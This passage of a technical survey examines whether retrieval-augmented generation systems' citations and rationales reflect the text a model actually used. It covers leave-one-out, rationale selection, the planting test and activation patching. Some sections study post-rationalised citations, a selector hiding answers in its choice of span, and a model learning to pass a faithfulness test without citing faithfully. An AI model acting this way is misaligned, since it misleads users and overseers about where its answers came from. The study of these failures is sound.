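In the same study, a language model judged which documents supported the answers. Embedding similarity agreed with the judge about as well overall as leave-one-out did, and leave-one-out was better only at identifying the main source. These results are consistent if the judge was assessing support, which depends on the text, while choosing new chunks required knowing what the generator had used.

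### Why a similar chunk may have no effect

A chunk can be relevant without being useful. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines the utility of retrieved chunks as how much they change the quality of the answer, compared with answering without them. C is relevant to a question about the bridge, but its utility is zero because it has no date.

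*Less is More for RAG* (2026) tested whether ranking quality predicts answer quality on 2,724 items from Natural Questions. BM25 supplied five candidate chunks for each question, and only their selection and order varied. The generator was Qwen 2.5 7B with fixed settings. A standard measure of ranking quality, based on human relevance labels, did not reliably predict the F1 score of the answers. It was less reliable when the prompt could hold five chunks than when it could hold one.

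This is partly because a relevance label or similarity score applies to one chunk at a time, while a chunk's usefulness depends on the other chunks in the context. B's similarity score is 0.71 whether or not the context also includes A, which makes B redundant.

The number of chunks matters too. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that, in prompts with little repetition, the generator used 57.5% of the chunks when given two but only 16.4% when given 24. They describe this as diluted attention. However, the total number of chunks used rose from about 1.2 to 3.9. Lower-ranked chunks were also less likely to contain a correct answer. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the chance was 47% for a chunk in the top five and 21% for one ranked 11 to 30.

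The instructions can also leave good chunks unused. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a single answer written from 24 chunks covered 25% of the known correct answers, while twelve answers, each written from two new chunks, together covered 40%. When they told the generator to list every supported interpretation and gave it as much room as the twelve answers had, one answer from 24 chunks covered 38%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from asking for one answer to a question that had several, although they present it as a limit on what a generator can extract from a long prompt.

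### Position and distraction

A chunk's position in the prompt could also affect how much the generator uses it, since earlier research found that models have trouble using information in the middle of long prompts. In the RAG-E experiments, the first chunks received more credit for all three generators when the chunks were in rank order. When Randl and colleagues shuffled the chunks but still described them in the prompt as ranked by relevance, the credit was spread evenly over the positions. The extra credit for the first chunks was therefore mainly due to their content. Randl and colleagues think their prompts were too short for position to matter, so the result may not hold for chunks several times as long.

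Distracting chunks are a different problem because they do affect the answer. Chunk D uses the same words as a good source but gives the wrong year. A retriever that rewards matching words cannot tell a misleading chunk from a helpful one. Chang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* that relevant but misleading text can lead a generator to a wrong answer.

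Their remedy is to train the ranking on the generator's answers. They used questions about images, which the generator answered with yes or no or by choosing from a list. They put candidate texts in the prompt one at a time and labelled a text positive if the generator answered correctly. They then trained a reranker to rank positive texts above negative ones. This worked better than training on the original ranking, on random pairs, or on how much each text raised the probability of the correct answer. Updating the labels during training improved results by up to 2.58 percentage points.

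Such a reranker's score is closer to a prediction of usefulness than an ordinary similarity score. But the labels are imperfect. A useless text looks helpful when the generator can answer correctly without it or gets a yes-or-no question right by chance. Because the generator receives one text at a time, chunks P and Q, which give the engineer's birth year only when combined, would probably both get negative labels.

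### Is disagreement a fault?

The terms "wasted retrieval" and "noise distraction" imply that the retriever was right and the generator was wrong. The bridge example counts as both when *k* is 1, but the generator correctly ignored a chunk without a date and relied on two that gave the date. Randl and colleagues report a similar case from PopQA, in which the question was who wrote "And did those feet in ancient time". The retriever matched the phrase "ancient time" and returned texts including some on Egyptian pharaohs. Qwen replied that the documents did not contain the information, and correctly named William Blake.

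The same pattern of scores can have different causes, which call for different repairs:

| Similarity and effect | Bridge example | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| High score, no effect, no answer in the chunk | C | Retriever |
| High score, no effect when removed alone | A, while B is present | Neither; test A and B together |
| Contains the answer, no effect even without its duplicates | A and B, if the generator knew the date | Neither, unless the answer has to come from the texts |
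| Low score, large effect, right answer | The engineer's report, if it came last | Retriever |
| Low score, large effect, wrong answer | D, if the answer was "1936" | Generator |

Similarity scores separate chunks on the right subject from the rest of the collection fairly well, and ranks can help to decide how far down the list to read, but similarity is a poor guide to which chunks in the prompt produced the answer. To place a real case in the table, someone must also check whether each chunk contains the right answer, because neither a similarity score nor a Shapley value depends on that.

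## How are rationale spans extracted and tested?

A reader can check whether a chunk contains the right answer more quickly by reading a rationale such as "opened in 1932" than by reading the whole 100-word chunk. How much the rationale shows about where the answer came from depends partly on whether the system chose it before or after the generator wrote the answer.

### Selecting spans before answering

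Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks to work in sequence. A selector reads the whole text and marks the words to keep, and a predictor sees only those words. In their example of a beer review, the selector keeps "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and the predictor gives the beer's appearance five stars. Nobody tells the selector which words to keep. Instead, training minimises one cost for both networks:

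cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between keeping and dropping)

The first term favours spans that contain enough information, the second favours short ones, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. A 145-word review has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, so training uses only a small sample of them.

People had labelled the sentences of about 1,000 reviews by topic. For appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences labelled as being about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that chose words by attention weights. These percentages measure plausibility. Separately, the design guarantees that the predictor can't use unselected words, because it never receives them.

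Ordinary RAG gives the same guarantee for whole chunks, since the generator sees only what the retriever returns. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, narrowed the selection to spans and extended it to long answers and summaries. Their method has three steps:

1. Select the relevant spans, such as "a steel arch" in chunk C and "opened in 1932" in chunk A.
2. Group the spans by the sentence they will go into, and put the groups in order.
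3. Write one sentence from each group, given the sentences written so far.

Each group then serves as the citation for its sentence. Slobodkin and colleagues compared this with a method that cites whole documents and had people check whether the cited text fully supported each sentence.

| Task | Cited text | Sentences fully supported | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
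| Summaries | Spans | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Answers to questions | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answers to questions | Spans | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

Checking took roughly half as long, but the version that people tested did not restrict the generator to the spans. It prompted Gemini with the documents and put markers around the selected spans, so the model could also read the text nearby. This probably affected the output. Of 109 sentences that people judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as a selected span or in the next one.

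A fine-tuned version does pass on only the spans. It scored lower than a prompted version on an automatic test of support (52.7% against 78.7% in question answering), but its model had only 447 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence that strict selection lowers quality. Even this version's citations can miss a source, because the model also reads its earlier sentences. A fact from the first group of spans can reappear in the third sentence, which cites only the third group.

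### Finding spans after the answer

A simpler method is to let the generator answer from the full context and look for supporting text afterwards. A matching rule might search the chunks for "1932" and return the sentences in A and B that contain it. A second model can also find paraphrases.

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MEGAMEM*, use a second model in a system that searches over 500,000 company documents. Once the answer is fixed, this model runs as a separate module and identifies the documents that support the answer's claims. This cut the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31. Answer quality stayed the same because the module cannot change the answer.

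Song and colleagues say that the module removes "unsupported or unused" sources. Its only inputs are the answer and the documents, so it can check whether a document supports the answer but not whether the document was used to produce it.

Wallat and colleagues call citations added in a separate later step unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model arrived at the answer. That criticism is fair for matching rules and support checkers, although their citations can still name the right chunk by luck. But leave-one-out and ContextCite also run after the answer, and they measure dependence because they rerun the generator on a changed context.

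### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Ablation can test a rationale from any of these designs. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with rationales marked by people, defined two measures:

comprehensiveness = p(answer | full context) − p(answer | context without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(answer | full context) − p(answer | rationale only)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it makes the answer less likely. It has *low* sufficiency, despite the name, because the answer should stay about as likely when only the rationale is kept. The table applies both measures to the bridge example and to the question about the engineer's birth year, for which chunks P and Q are both necessary.

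| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's date sentence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| A's and B's date sentences | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C's description of the design | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| P, for the birth year | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A's date sentence is enough for the answer but not needed, because B gives the same date. P is needed, but it can't support the answer on its own. A reader who wants to verify the date can rely on A's sentence alone, while someone who wants to know what the answer depends on needs both A's and B's.

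A score of 0 on both measures is ambiguous, because it can also occur when the generator doesn't need the context. If the generator had memorized the date and gave "1932" a probability of 0.90 with an empty context, every sentence in the prompt, including C's description, would score 0 on both measures. Measuring the probability of "1932" with no context distinguishes this case from the bridge example, where that probability is 0.10.

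The measures also don't penalise long rationales, so using the entire context as the rationale gives scores of 0.80 and 0, the best possible result here. For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues therefore test the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

### Training a model on ablation results

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the two tests into a training signal. Their model writes a statement *r* and then lists the numbers of the context sentences that it cites. With *E* for the cited sentences and *C* for the full context, the reward is

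reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

This is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, calculated with log-probabilities. The log-probability given the full context appears in both terms and cancels out, so each candidate citation needs only two runs of the model.

In the bridge example, citing both date sentences gets a reward of ln 0.90 − ln 0.10 = 2.20. Citing only A's date sentence gets 0, and citing only C's description gets −2.20. Citing A, B and C also gets 2.20, so the reward does not penalize adding C.

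Chuang and colleagues started with an 8B model that earlier researchers had trained to cite sentences, and used the reward in two ways. In best-of-ten sampling, the model proposes ten citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses that make the same statements, one with the original citations and one with the best-of-ten citations. The training set had 2,000 document-question pairs and no human labels. The table gives averages over five long-context datasets of questions and summaries.

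| Method | Citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Preference training, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| ContextCite with 256 prompts | 68.9 | 100.8 |

Without a penalty for length, a model could learn to cite more sentences instead of better ones, because the best-of-ten citations tended to be slightly longer. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the original citations until both versions were equally long. Without this balancing, the average citation grew to 152.9 tokens and F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below the starting model's 64.1. With balancing, F1 rose to 71.5. Extending training to 8,000 examples brought the problem back, with citations averaging 195.2 tokens and an F1 of 64.4.

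Chuang and colleagues describe SelfCite as teaching a model contributive attribution, which means citing the text that the model used to generate its answer. However, the F1 scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The results therefore show that an ablation reward improves support, but not how often the citations point to the text that the model used. For the same reason, ContextCite's lower score doesn't show that it is worse at finding that text.

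When the reward is used for best-of-ten sampling, the system has already run the ablation for the citation it displays and could show readers the result. Preference training alone makes good citations more likely, but the system runs no ablation when it answers, so the displayed citation is untested.

### Human highlights and entailment checks

Many evaluations of rationales compare them with spans that people marked. DeYoung and colleagues count two spans as a match if they share more than half of the words they cover together. If a person marked "the bridge opened in 1932" and the system chose "opened in 1932", the spans share three of five words, so they match. Choosing "1932" alone would share only one of five and fail to match, even though the date is all the user needs.

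A ranking of words can agree with human judgment without identifying the words that affect the model's output. On an ERASER dataset of medical trial reports, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by attention weights and by gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each word), then scored each ranking's agreement with human highlights from 0 to 1. Attention scored 0.506, while gradients scored 0.016, about the same as a random ranking. But on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's predicted probability drops when the top-ranked words are removed, attention scored −0.002, no better than random, and gradients scored 0.046. The underlying model was poor at the task, so these results are weak evidence about better models.

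The other common test estimates whether the rationale implies the answer. It uses an entailment model, a network trained to judge whether one text implies another. "The bridge opened in 1932" passes for both A and B, but D's sentence about another bridge should fail.

Entailment checks take little effort but are imprecise. Slobodkin and colleagues chose the entailment model that agreed better with their annotators, yet its results had a rank correlation of only 0.52 with the human judgments. The results also depend on how a system cuts its spans. When the team extended the spans from one fine-tuned version to full sentences, the share of summary sentences that passed rose from 48.9% to 83.9%. The extra text probably added real support in some cases and only repaired fragments in others, such as "opened in 1932", which doesn't name the bridge.

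Both tests measure whether the rationale supports the answer, not whether the generator used it, because neither test involves the generator. The human comparison needs only the rationale and the human-marked spans, and the entailment check needs only the rationale and the answer. In Wallat and colleagues' terms, an entailment check tests whether a citation is correct, but doesn't test the causal condition for a faithful citation.

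### Do attribution metrics transfer between datasets?

Automatic scores are less dependable than their wide use suggests, even as measures of support. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, June 2026) compared eight of them with human judgments of whether the cited evidence supported each generated sentence. The table shows the AUROC of four of them, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens, and MiniCheck is a model built for checking claims against documents.

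| Dataset | Shared words | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.884 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.791 |

Ding and colleagues counted a score as transferable if it stayed within the confidence interval of the best score on each of the first four datasets. None of the eight scores met this criterion. The entailment model was the best on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA, where BERTScore was the best.

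Long evidence may explain why the entailment model failed on LFQA, where the evidence runs to about 320 words. The same model did best on HAGRID, where the evidence consists of short quotes. That result also rules out long answers as the only cause. Doubling the amount of text the model could read made no difference. Another entailment model, trained on fact-checking data, scored 0.720 on LFQA, so the failure doesn't extend to all entailment models.

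Choosing a metric by its performance on other datasets also worked badly. Ding and colleagues picked the score with the best average on three datasets, applied it to the fourth, and repeated this for each dataset. The chosen score fell short of the best one by 0.172 on average. Using MiniCheck on all four datasets fell short by only 0.044, but that comparison favors MiniCheck, because identifying it as the best default required results from all four.

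A large language model used as a judge was steadier, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no valid score for 15% of the sampled items. In a separate test, two such models agreed closely with each other but only moderately with people, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. It is worth comparing an automatic support score with human labels on a sample of your own data before relying on it.

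### Is select-then-answer faithful by construction?

If testing whether a text supports an answer can't show that the model used it, a design that guarantees use would be valuable. DeYoung and colleagues regard models that select text first as "inherently faithful", because we know from their design which text the predictor received. They didn't calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency for these models.

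If the generator receives only "opened in 1932", its answer can depend only on that span, the question and parametric memory. This guarantee does not ensure that the generator uses the span, because the date may already be in parametric memory. It also does not cover why the selector, which processes all the retrieved text, chose that span.

Suppose the selector misclassifies D as a text about the right bridge and passes on only "opened in 1936". The generator answers "1936", and the rationale appears to support it. The mistake happened in the selector, but a reader can't see it from the span, which omits the name of the other bridge.

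*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a more general form of this problem, called the dominant selector. This selector bases its decision on one span but passes a different one to the predictor, chosen to lead it to the same decision. In one of the paper's invented examples, the selector is given a product review with both praise and complaints and passes on only the word "nice". The word trivially supports a positive verdict but does not show how the selector weighed the complaints.

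The choice of span can even encode the answer. Suppose the user asks whether the bridge opened before 1935. A selector could read the date in A, then give the predictor C's first sentence for "yes" and C's second sentence for "no". A predictor trained alongside it could learn this code and answer correctly from text that contains no date. A choice among 16 sentences can signal any of 16 answers. The span would pass the sufficiency test, because the predictor reaches its answer from that sentence alone. The same 2020 paper calls spans "Trojan explanations" when they have explanatory power but the user misunderstands them.

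Joint training allows such codes because the training objective used by Lei and colleagues rewards any short span that leads to the right prediction. One ERASER result may be an example. On a task of judging claims as supported or refuted, a jointly trained model that had seen no human rationales had an F1 score of 0.718, although the words it selected had no overlap with the human rationales. Adding human rationales to its training raised the overlap but left the F1 score almost unchanged, at 0.719. DeYoung and colleagues don't explain this. The selected words may have carried a hidden signal, or the predictor may have judged the claims from their wording alone.

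Codes are less of a worry when developers prompt an existing language model, as Slobodkin and colleagues did with Gemini, because the generator has never learned a code from the selector. However, a dominant selector is still possible.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Separate training.** *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) presents this as a way around the difficulty of training both networks at once. It also removes the selector's incentive to develop a code, although the predictor can still learn accidental patterns in what the selector keeps.
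- **Human rationales as training data.** In ERASER, a selector trained on human rationales and a separately trained predictor reached 0.877 on the same task of judging claims, with high overlap. On film reviews, the pair scored 0.860, below the 0.914 of a jointly trained model that had also seen human rationales. This approach requires people to mark many texts.
- **A span for each possible answer.** DeYoung and colleagues describe a design that selects separate evidence for each answer. For the bridge, it might show A's sentence for 1932 and D's for 1936, so a reader could see that D is about another bridge.
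- **Ties to the full text.** *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) aims to keep the selected rationale aligned with the full input. It also cites a design in which the selector and predictor share an encoder. Sharing gives up the independence between the two that DeYoung and colleagues assume when they call such models faithful.

Developers can also test the selector directly. If the selector and its generator have learned a code, giving the selected span to a generator that was never trained with the selector would expose it, because the new generator could not decode the span. Deleting D before the selection step would show whether the selector's choice depended on D, which tests of the generator alone cannot show.

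## Do the model's own citations point to the text it used?

Many RAG systems have no separate selector or support checker. The generator writes its own citations, usually by putting the number of a chunk from the prompt after a sentence. It could pick that number by finding a chunk whose wording resembles the sentence it has just written. A citation may therefore be no better evidence of an answer's origin than text that someone matched to it afterwards, even though the same model wrote both the answer and the citation.

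In post-rationalisation, a model answers from memory and then cites a chunk that matches the answer. Wallat and colleagues suspected that this matching relies on shallow cues such as shared words, and they designed a test for it.

### The planting test

If a citation is faithful, they reason, adding irrelevant text to the context should not change it as long as the answer stays the same. The test has four steps:

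1. Have the model answer a question with citations.
2. Copy a few cited words from the answer and add them to the end of a different chunk.
3. Run the model again with the altered chunk in the prompt.
4. Check whether the model now cites the altered chunk for those words.

In the bridge example, the generator might write "The bridge opened in 1932" and cite A. Someone then adds "1932" to the end of C, the description of the design, and asks the same question again. If the generator now cites C, the bare number was enough to change the citation.

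Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions. With Cohere's prompt, the model first predicts which chunks are relevant and which ones to cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them. The copied statements averaged two to four tokens. One was "Emperor penguin", which states no fact on its own.

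| Chunk that received the words | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random chunk, added to the prompt | 12% |
| Relevant chunk that the answer had not cited | 57% |
| Chunk that the answer had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract overstates the result by presenting 57% as the share of unfaithful citations. The figure is how often the model cited a chunk after someone had altered it to attract a citation. Ordinary prompts contain no planted words, so the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers could be much lower, or higher.

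The gap between 12% and 57% also suggests that Command R+ did more than match words, since the random chunks contained the same kind of planted words as the relevant ones. One possible reason is that the first step of Cohere's prompt let the model dismiss a random chunk as irrelevant before it began citing.

### A control without planted words

A model might cite an altered chunk even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore repeated the test with a control and subtracted the result:

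effect of planting = P(cites the chunk | words planted) − P(cites the chunk | same prompt, no words planted)

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. They used BM25 to retrieve five chunks per question and told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters. After the second run, they found the sentence that best matched the original and checked which chunk it cited.

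In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

For chunks the original answer didn't cite, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly, so a model that always picks the most likely token repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the chunk. The raw rate therefore equals the effect of planting, with no control rate to subtract.

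For chunks that the answer had already cited for another sentence, counting a citation anywhere in the new answer is misleading. Qwen cited the altered chunk in 79–90% of cases by this count, which could be mistaken for frequent post-rationalisation, but the control rate is 100% because the researchers chose chunks that were already cited. By this count, planting the statement made citations to the chunk less common. Counting only the citation on the matching sentence avoids the problem. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted statement itself, so their 55% probably doesn't have this fault.

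Random chunks bring in new text as well as the planted words, so the study also tested random chunks without planted words as a control. In that control, the four models cited the random chunk in only 17 of 7,625 cases. The table shows the effect of planting for Qwen, counted on the matching sentence.

| Dataset | Uncited chunk | Chunk from another question | Chunk cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
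| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 10.6% |

The figures in the last column are uncertain for the first three datasets, which supplied only 61 to 123 suitable sentences each. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the first column as about one unfaithful citation in seven on questions about Wikipedia. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but QAMPARI also uses Wikipedia and its rate is one in eleven. The rate for RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers, is far lower. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences matters, and they advise against quoting a rate from one dataset as a property of a model.

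### Why 57% and 14% are hard to compare

Both figures concern uncited chunks and Natural Questions, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that Command R+ post-rationalises four times as often as Qwen.

| | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted words | Short statement that the model had cited | Four long consecutive words |
| Altered chunk | One that the model had judged relevant | Any uncited chunk from the search |
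| Citations allowed | Several for one statement | Exactly one per sentence |
| Cases counted | Only those where the statement reappeared | All |
| Prompt | Four steps | One step |

The number of citations allowed may matter most. To cite the altered chunk, Qwen had to replace its original citation, while Command R+ could make the smaller change of adding a second one.

The choice of cases explains only part of the gap. Command R+ repeated the old statement in 63–70% of its new answers, and Wallat and colleagues calculated their rates from those answers alone. Even if none of the other answers had counted as citing the altered chunk, the 57% rate would fall only to 36–40%, still well above 14%. The remaining difference could come from the models, the prompts, the chunks or the citation format. Running Command R+ with the one-citation prompt would narrow down the cause.

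### What a moved citation establishes

The test shows that a few words at the end of a chunk can redirect a citation. Post-rationalisation is a larger claim, because it also says that the model produced the statement without relying on the chunk it cites. At least three things could have happened when the bridge citation moves from A to C:

- The generator read the date in A, as before, and then chose C for its wording. The answer came from the context, but the citation names the wrong chunk.
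- The generator took the date from the words planted in C. The new citation is then faithful.
- The generator knew the date and used neither chunk to produce it.

Only the third involves memory, and the new answer looks the same in all three. The citation's move also can't show that the first citation was unfaithful, since the generator may have used A when A was the best match. It does weaken the first citation as evidence, because the generator might have cited any chunk with the right words.

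The planted words may also turn the chunk into a real source. Khan and Bhuyan's rule would copy "bridge opened in 1932" from "The bridge opened in 1932". Adding those words to C, which describes the same bridge, makes C a good source for the date. Citing C would then be correct and consistent with an instruction to answer from the chunks. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this interpretation but have not checked by hand how often it applies. It seems especially plausible on Natural Questions, where all five chunks came from a single document for 186 of the 499 questions.

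The results for chunks from other questions suggest that real support only partly explains the citations. Words about a bridge make little sense at the end of a text about penguins, yet such chunks still received between half and three quarters as many citations as related ones. A cleaner test would plant words that match the answer but omit the fact, such as "the bridge opened in", so that C resembles the answer without supporting it. The Joker case happened to meet this condition because the copied words ended before the name of the role.

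A citation that stays the same may also be unfaithful. A generator that answered from memory could cite A both times because A's sentence is still the closest match. Some of the 86% of Natural Questions sentences that passed the test may therefore have unfaithful citations, and some of the 14% that failed may have faithful ones. Detecting answers from memory requires changing the fact itself wherever it appears in the chunks. Abbas and colleagues did this with the same Qwen model and traced 8.2% of the testable claims to memory, all of them with citations.

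### Does training for correct answers help?

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards to train models to search. The model attempts a question, a program compares its final answer with a reference answer, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A model trained to find answers in texts might also learn to cite the right texts.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three such search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave each agent the same five chunks and prompt as the original model and didn't let it search. For uncited chunks, the effect of planting changed by −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points for Search-R1, depending on the dataset, and by −1.6 to +0.8 for ReSearch. None of these changes was statistically significant.

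R-Search did worse than the original model on all four datasets, but only one difference was significant, a rise from 2.9% to 5.9% on RAGTruth. That difference was no longer significant when the words were planted in random chunks or when citations were counted anywhere in the answer, so it is weak evidence that the training did harm.

The evidence against an improvement is also weaker than it first appears. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more. On Natural Questions, a change of that size would halve the original rate of 14.0%, and the confidence interval for Search-R1 runs from −6.9 to +4.2. The results make it unlikely that the problem was almost eliminated, but a moderate improvement is still possible.

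The unfamiliar format may have affected the agents too. Their developers had trained them to run several searches. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. If it skipped the questions whose answers were hardest to cite, its rate would look better than it should.

Still, the lack of a clear improvement is unsurprising, because none of the rewards depended on citations. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words. But the model might learn to pass the test without learning to cite the text it used. Their planted words always come at the end of a chunk, so a model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the last few words of every chunk.

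### Asking the model which chunk mattered

A more direct approach is to ask the model which chunk influenced it most. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-70B on 200 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each question came with web texts on both sides, about nine on average. The prompt asked which document "would be most impactful if removed". Naphade then removed each document in turn and recorded the change in the probability of "yes". In only 26% of the questions had the model named the document whose removal changed that probability most.

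With nine documents, guessing would be right about 11% of the time, or on about 22 questions. The model was right on 52. That difference is too large to be luck, so the model's replies contained some information about its own behaviour, though far too little to rely on.

Naphade's conclusion that self-reports cannot establish a document's importance depends on taking leave-one-out as the truth, even when documents overlap. In the bridge example, all four chunks score zero, so a program that breaks ties by taking the first chunk would pick C and mark the model wrong for naming A.

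Overlap between documents affects these models' answers. In a separate experiment, Naphade gave Llama only documents that opposed its initial answer. Llama changed its answer on 69.8% of questions when the documents were paraphrases of a single text, and on 62.9% when they were distinct. Repeated text can therefore have a large joint effect, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 200 questions had overlapping documents.

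Small effects are another concern. Across the whole dataset, Llama's average probability of "yes" was 0.681 without documents and 0.688 with all of them. Documents supporting opposite answers may have cancelled each other out, so removing a single document could have had a larger effect, but the paper doesn't report the size of these effects. One prompt printed in the paper has the model write its probabilities as numbers. If the leave-one-out test used that prompt, rounding could have produced many ties.

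Such noise would lower the score even if the model's self-reports were perfect. If the largest effect were due to chance on half the questions, a perfect self-report would match it only about 55% of the time. The 26% therefore probably understates what the model can report. A fairer test would use only questions where one document has a clearly larger effect than the rest, or compare the replies with Shapley values.

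Citations can disagree with leave-one-out in the same way. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a HotpotQA question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents out of ten. Removing one of these had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. This is a single example, and removing some of the seven may have changed only the citations.

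### Does the model look back at the document?

The planting results suggest that a model chooses a source by comparing its finished sentence with the chunks. *Context or Knowledge* found a different process behind a simpler kind of report. Its four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then had to report whether the answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge.

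After the model had answered, but before they asked about its source, the researchers replaced some of the internal results that the model stores for each token. Replacing the results for the document never changed the model's report about its source, even though the model could quote the new document. The report changed every time they replaced the results for the question and answer with those from another run, where the question and answer had the same wording but the document was different.

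The models therefore relied on a record made while answering, and did not check the document again. That is encouraging, because such a record could in principle be accurate. But the researchers leave open whether the record shows that the model used the document or only that a supporting document was available. They also excluded runs in which the original report was not the expected one, so the experiment cannot measure how often such reports are right. The process may also differ when a model chooses among several chunks.

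### How Llama-3.1-8B decides to cite

To find the components responsible for citations, van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, each with one short document. In one example, the document in the relevant run states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, while the one in the irrelevant run states a similar fact about something else. The prompt tells the model to cite the document only if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge.

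After the answer, the model either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured its preference as the difference between the scores for these two tokens. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other, one location at a time, a technique called activation patching. The result is

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

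where each term is the preference for a citation in that run. Suppose the preference is 3 in the relevant run and −5 in the irrelevant one. If copying one component's activation raises −5 to −1, the score is 4/8, so that component restores half the difference.

No single component controls citation. The process they describe has three stages:

- **Matching the subject.** The first layer adds information to "Uganda" where it appears in the document, and the model carries this over to "Uganda" in the question. The question's wording is identical in both runs, but swapping the activation at that word is enough to restore or disrupt the citation.
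- **Combining signals.** Many components in layers 10 to 20 each contribute a little. Disrupting one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in layer 15 removes over 60% of the preference for citing, but no head restores more than about 30% by itself. This suggests that several conditions must hold together.
- **Choosing the token.** Later components, including a head in layer 24, raise the score of the opening bracket relative to the full stop.

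The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model may choose its citations in a process parallel to answering, using shallow cues such as a shared name. This would help explain the planting results for Command R+, since a relevant chunk is more likely than a random one to name the subject of the question. But Command R+ is a different model and was given a different prompt.

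However, the experiment can't show whether the model responded to the shared name, because the irrelevant documents differed from the relevant ones in both subject and answer. It didn't test a document like C, which names the right subject but doesn't contain the answer. If Llama cited such a document, that would be strong evidence that it relies on a shallow cue. If it didn't, matching the subject would be only the first of several checks.

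The researchers tested whether they had found the right components by strengthening or weakening them. Multiplying their outputs by 1.2 recovered over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of the components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but made the answers slightly less accurate. Across the full set of simple questions, strengthening the components also produced a few more unwarranted citations. The components appear to control how readily the model cites more than how well it judges when a citation is warranted.

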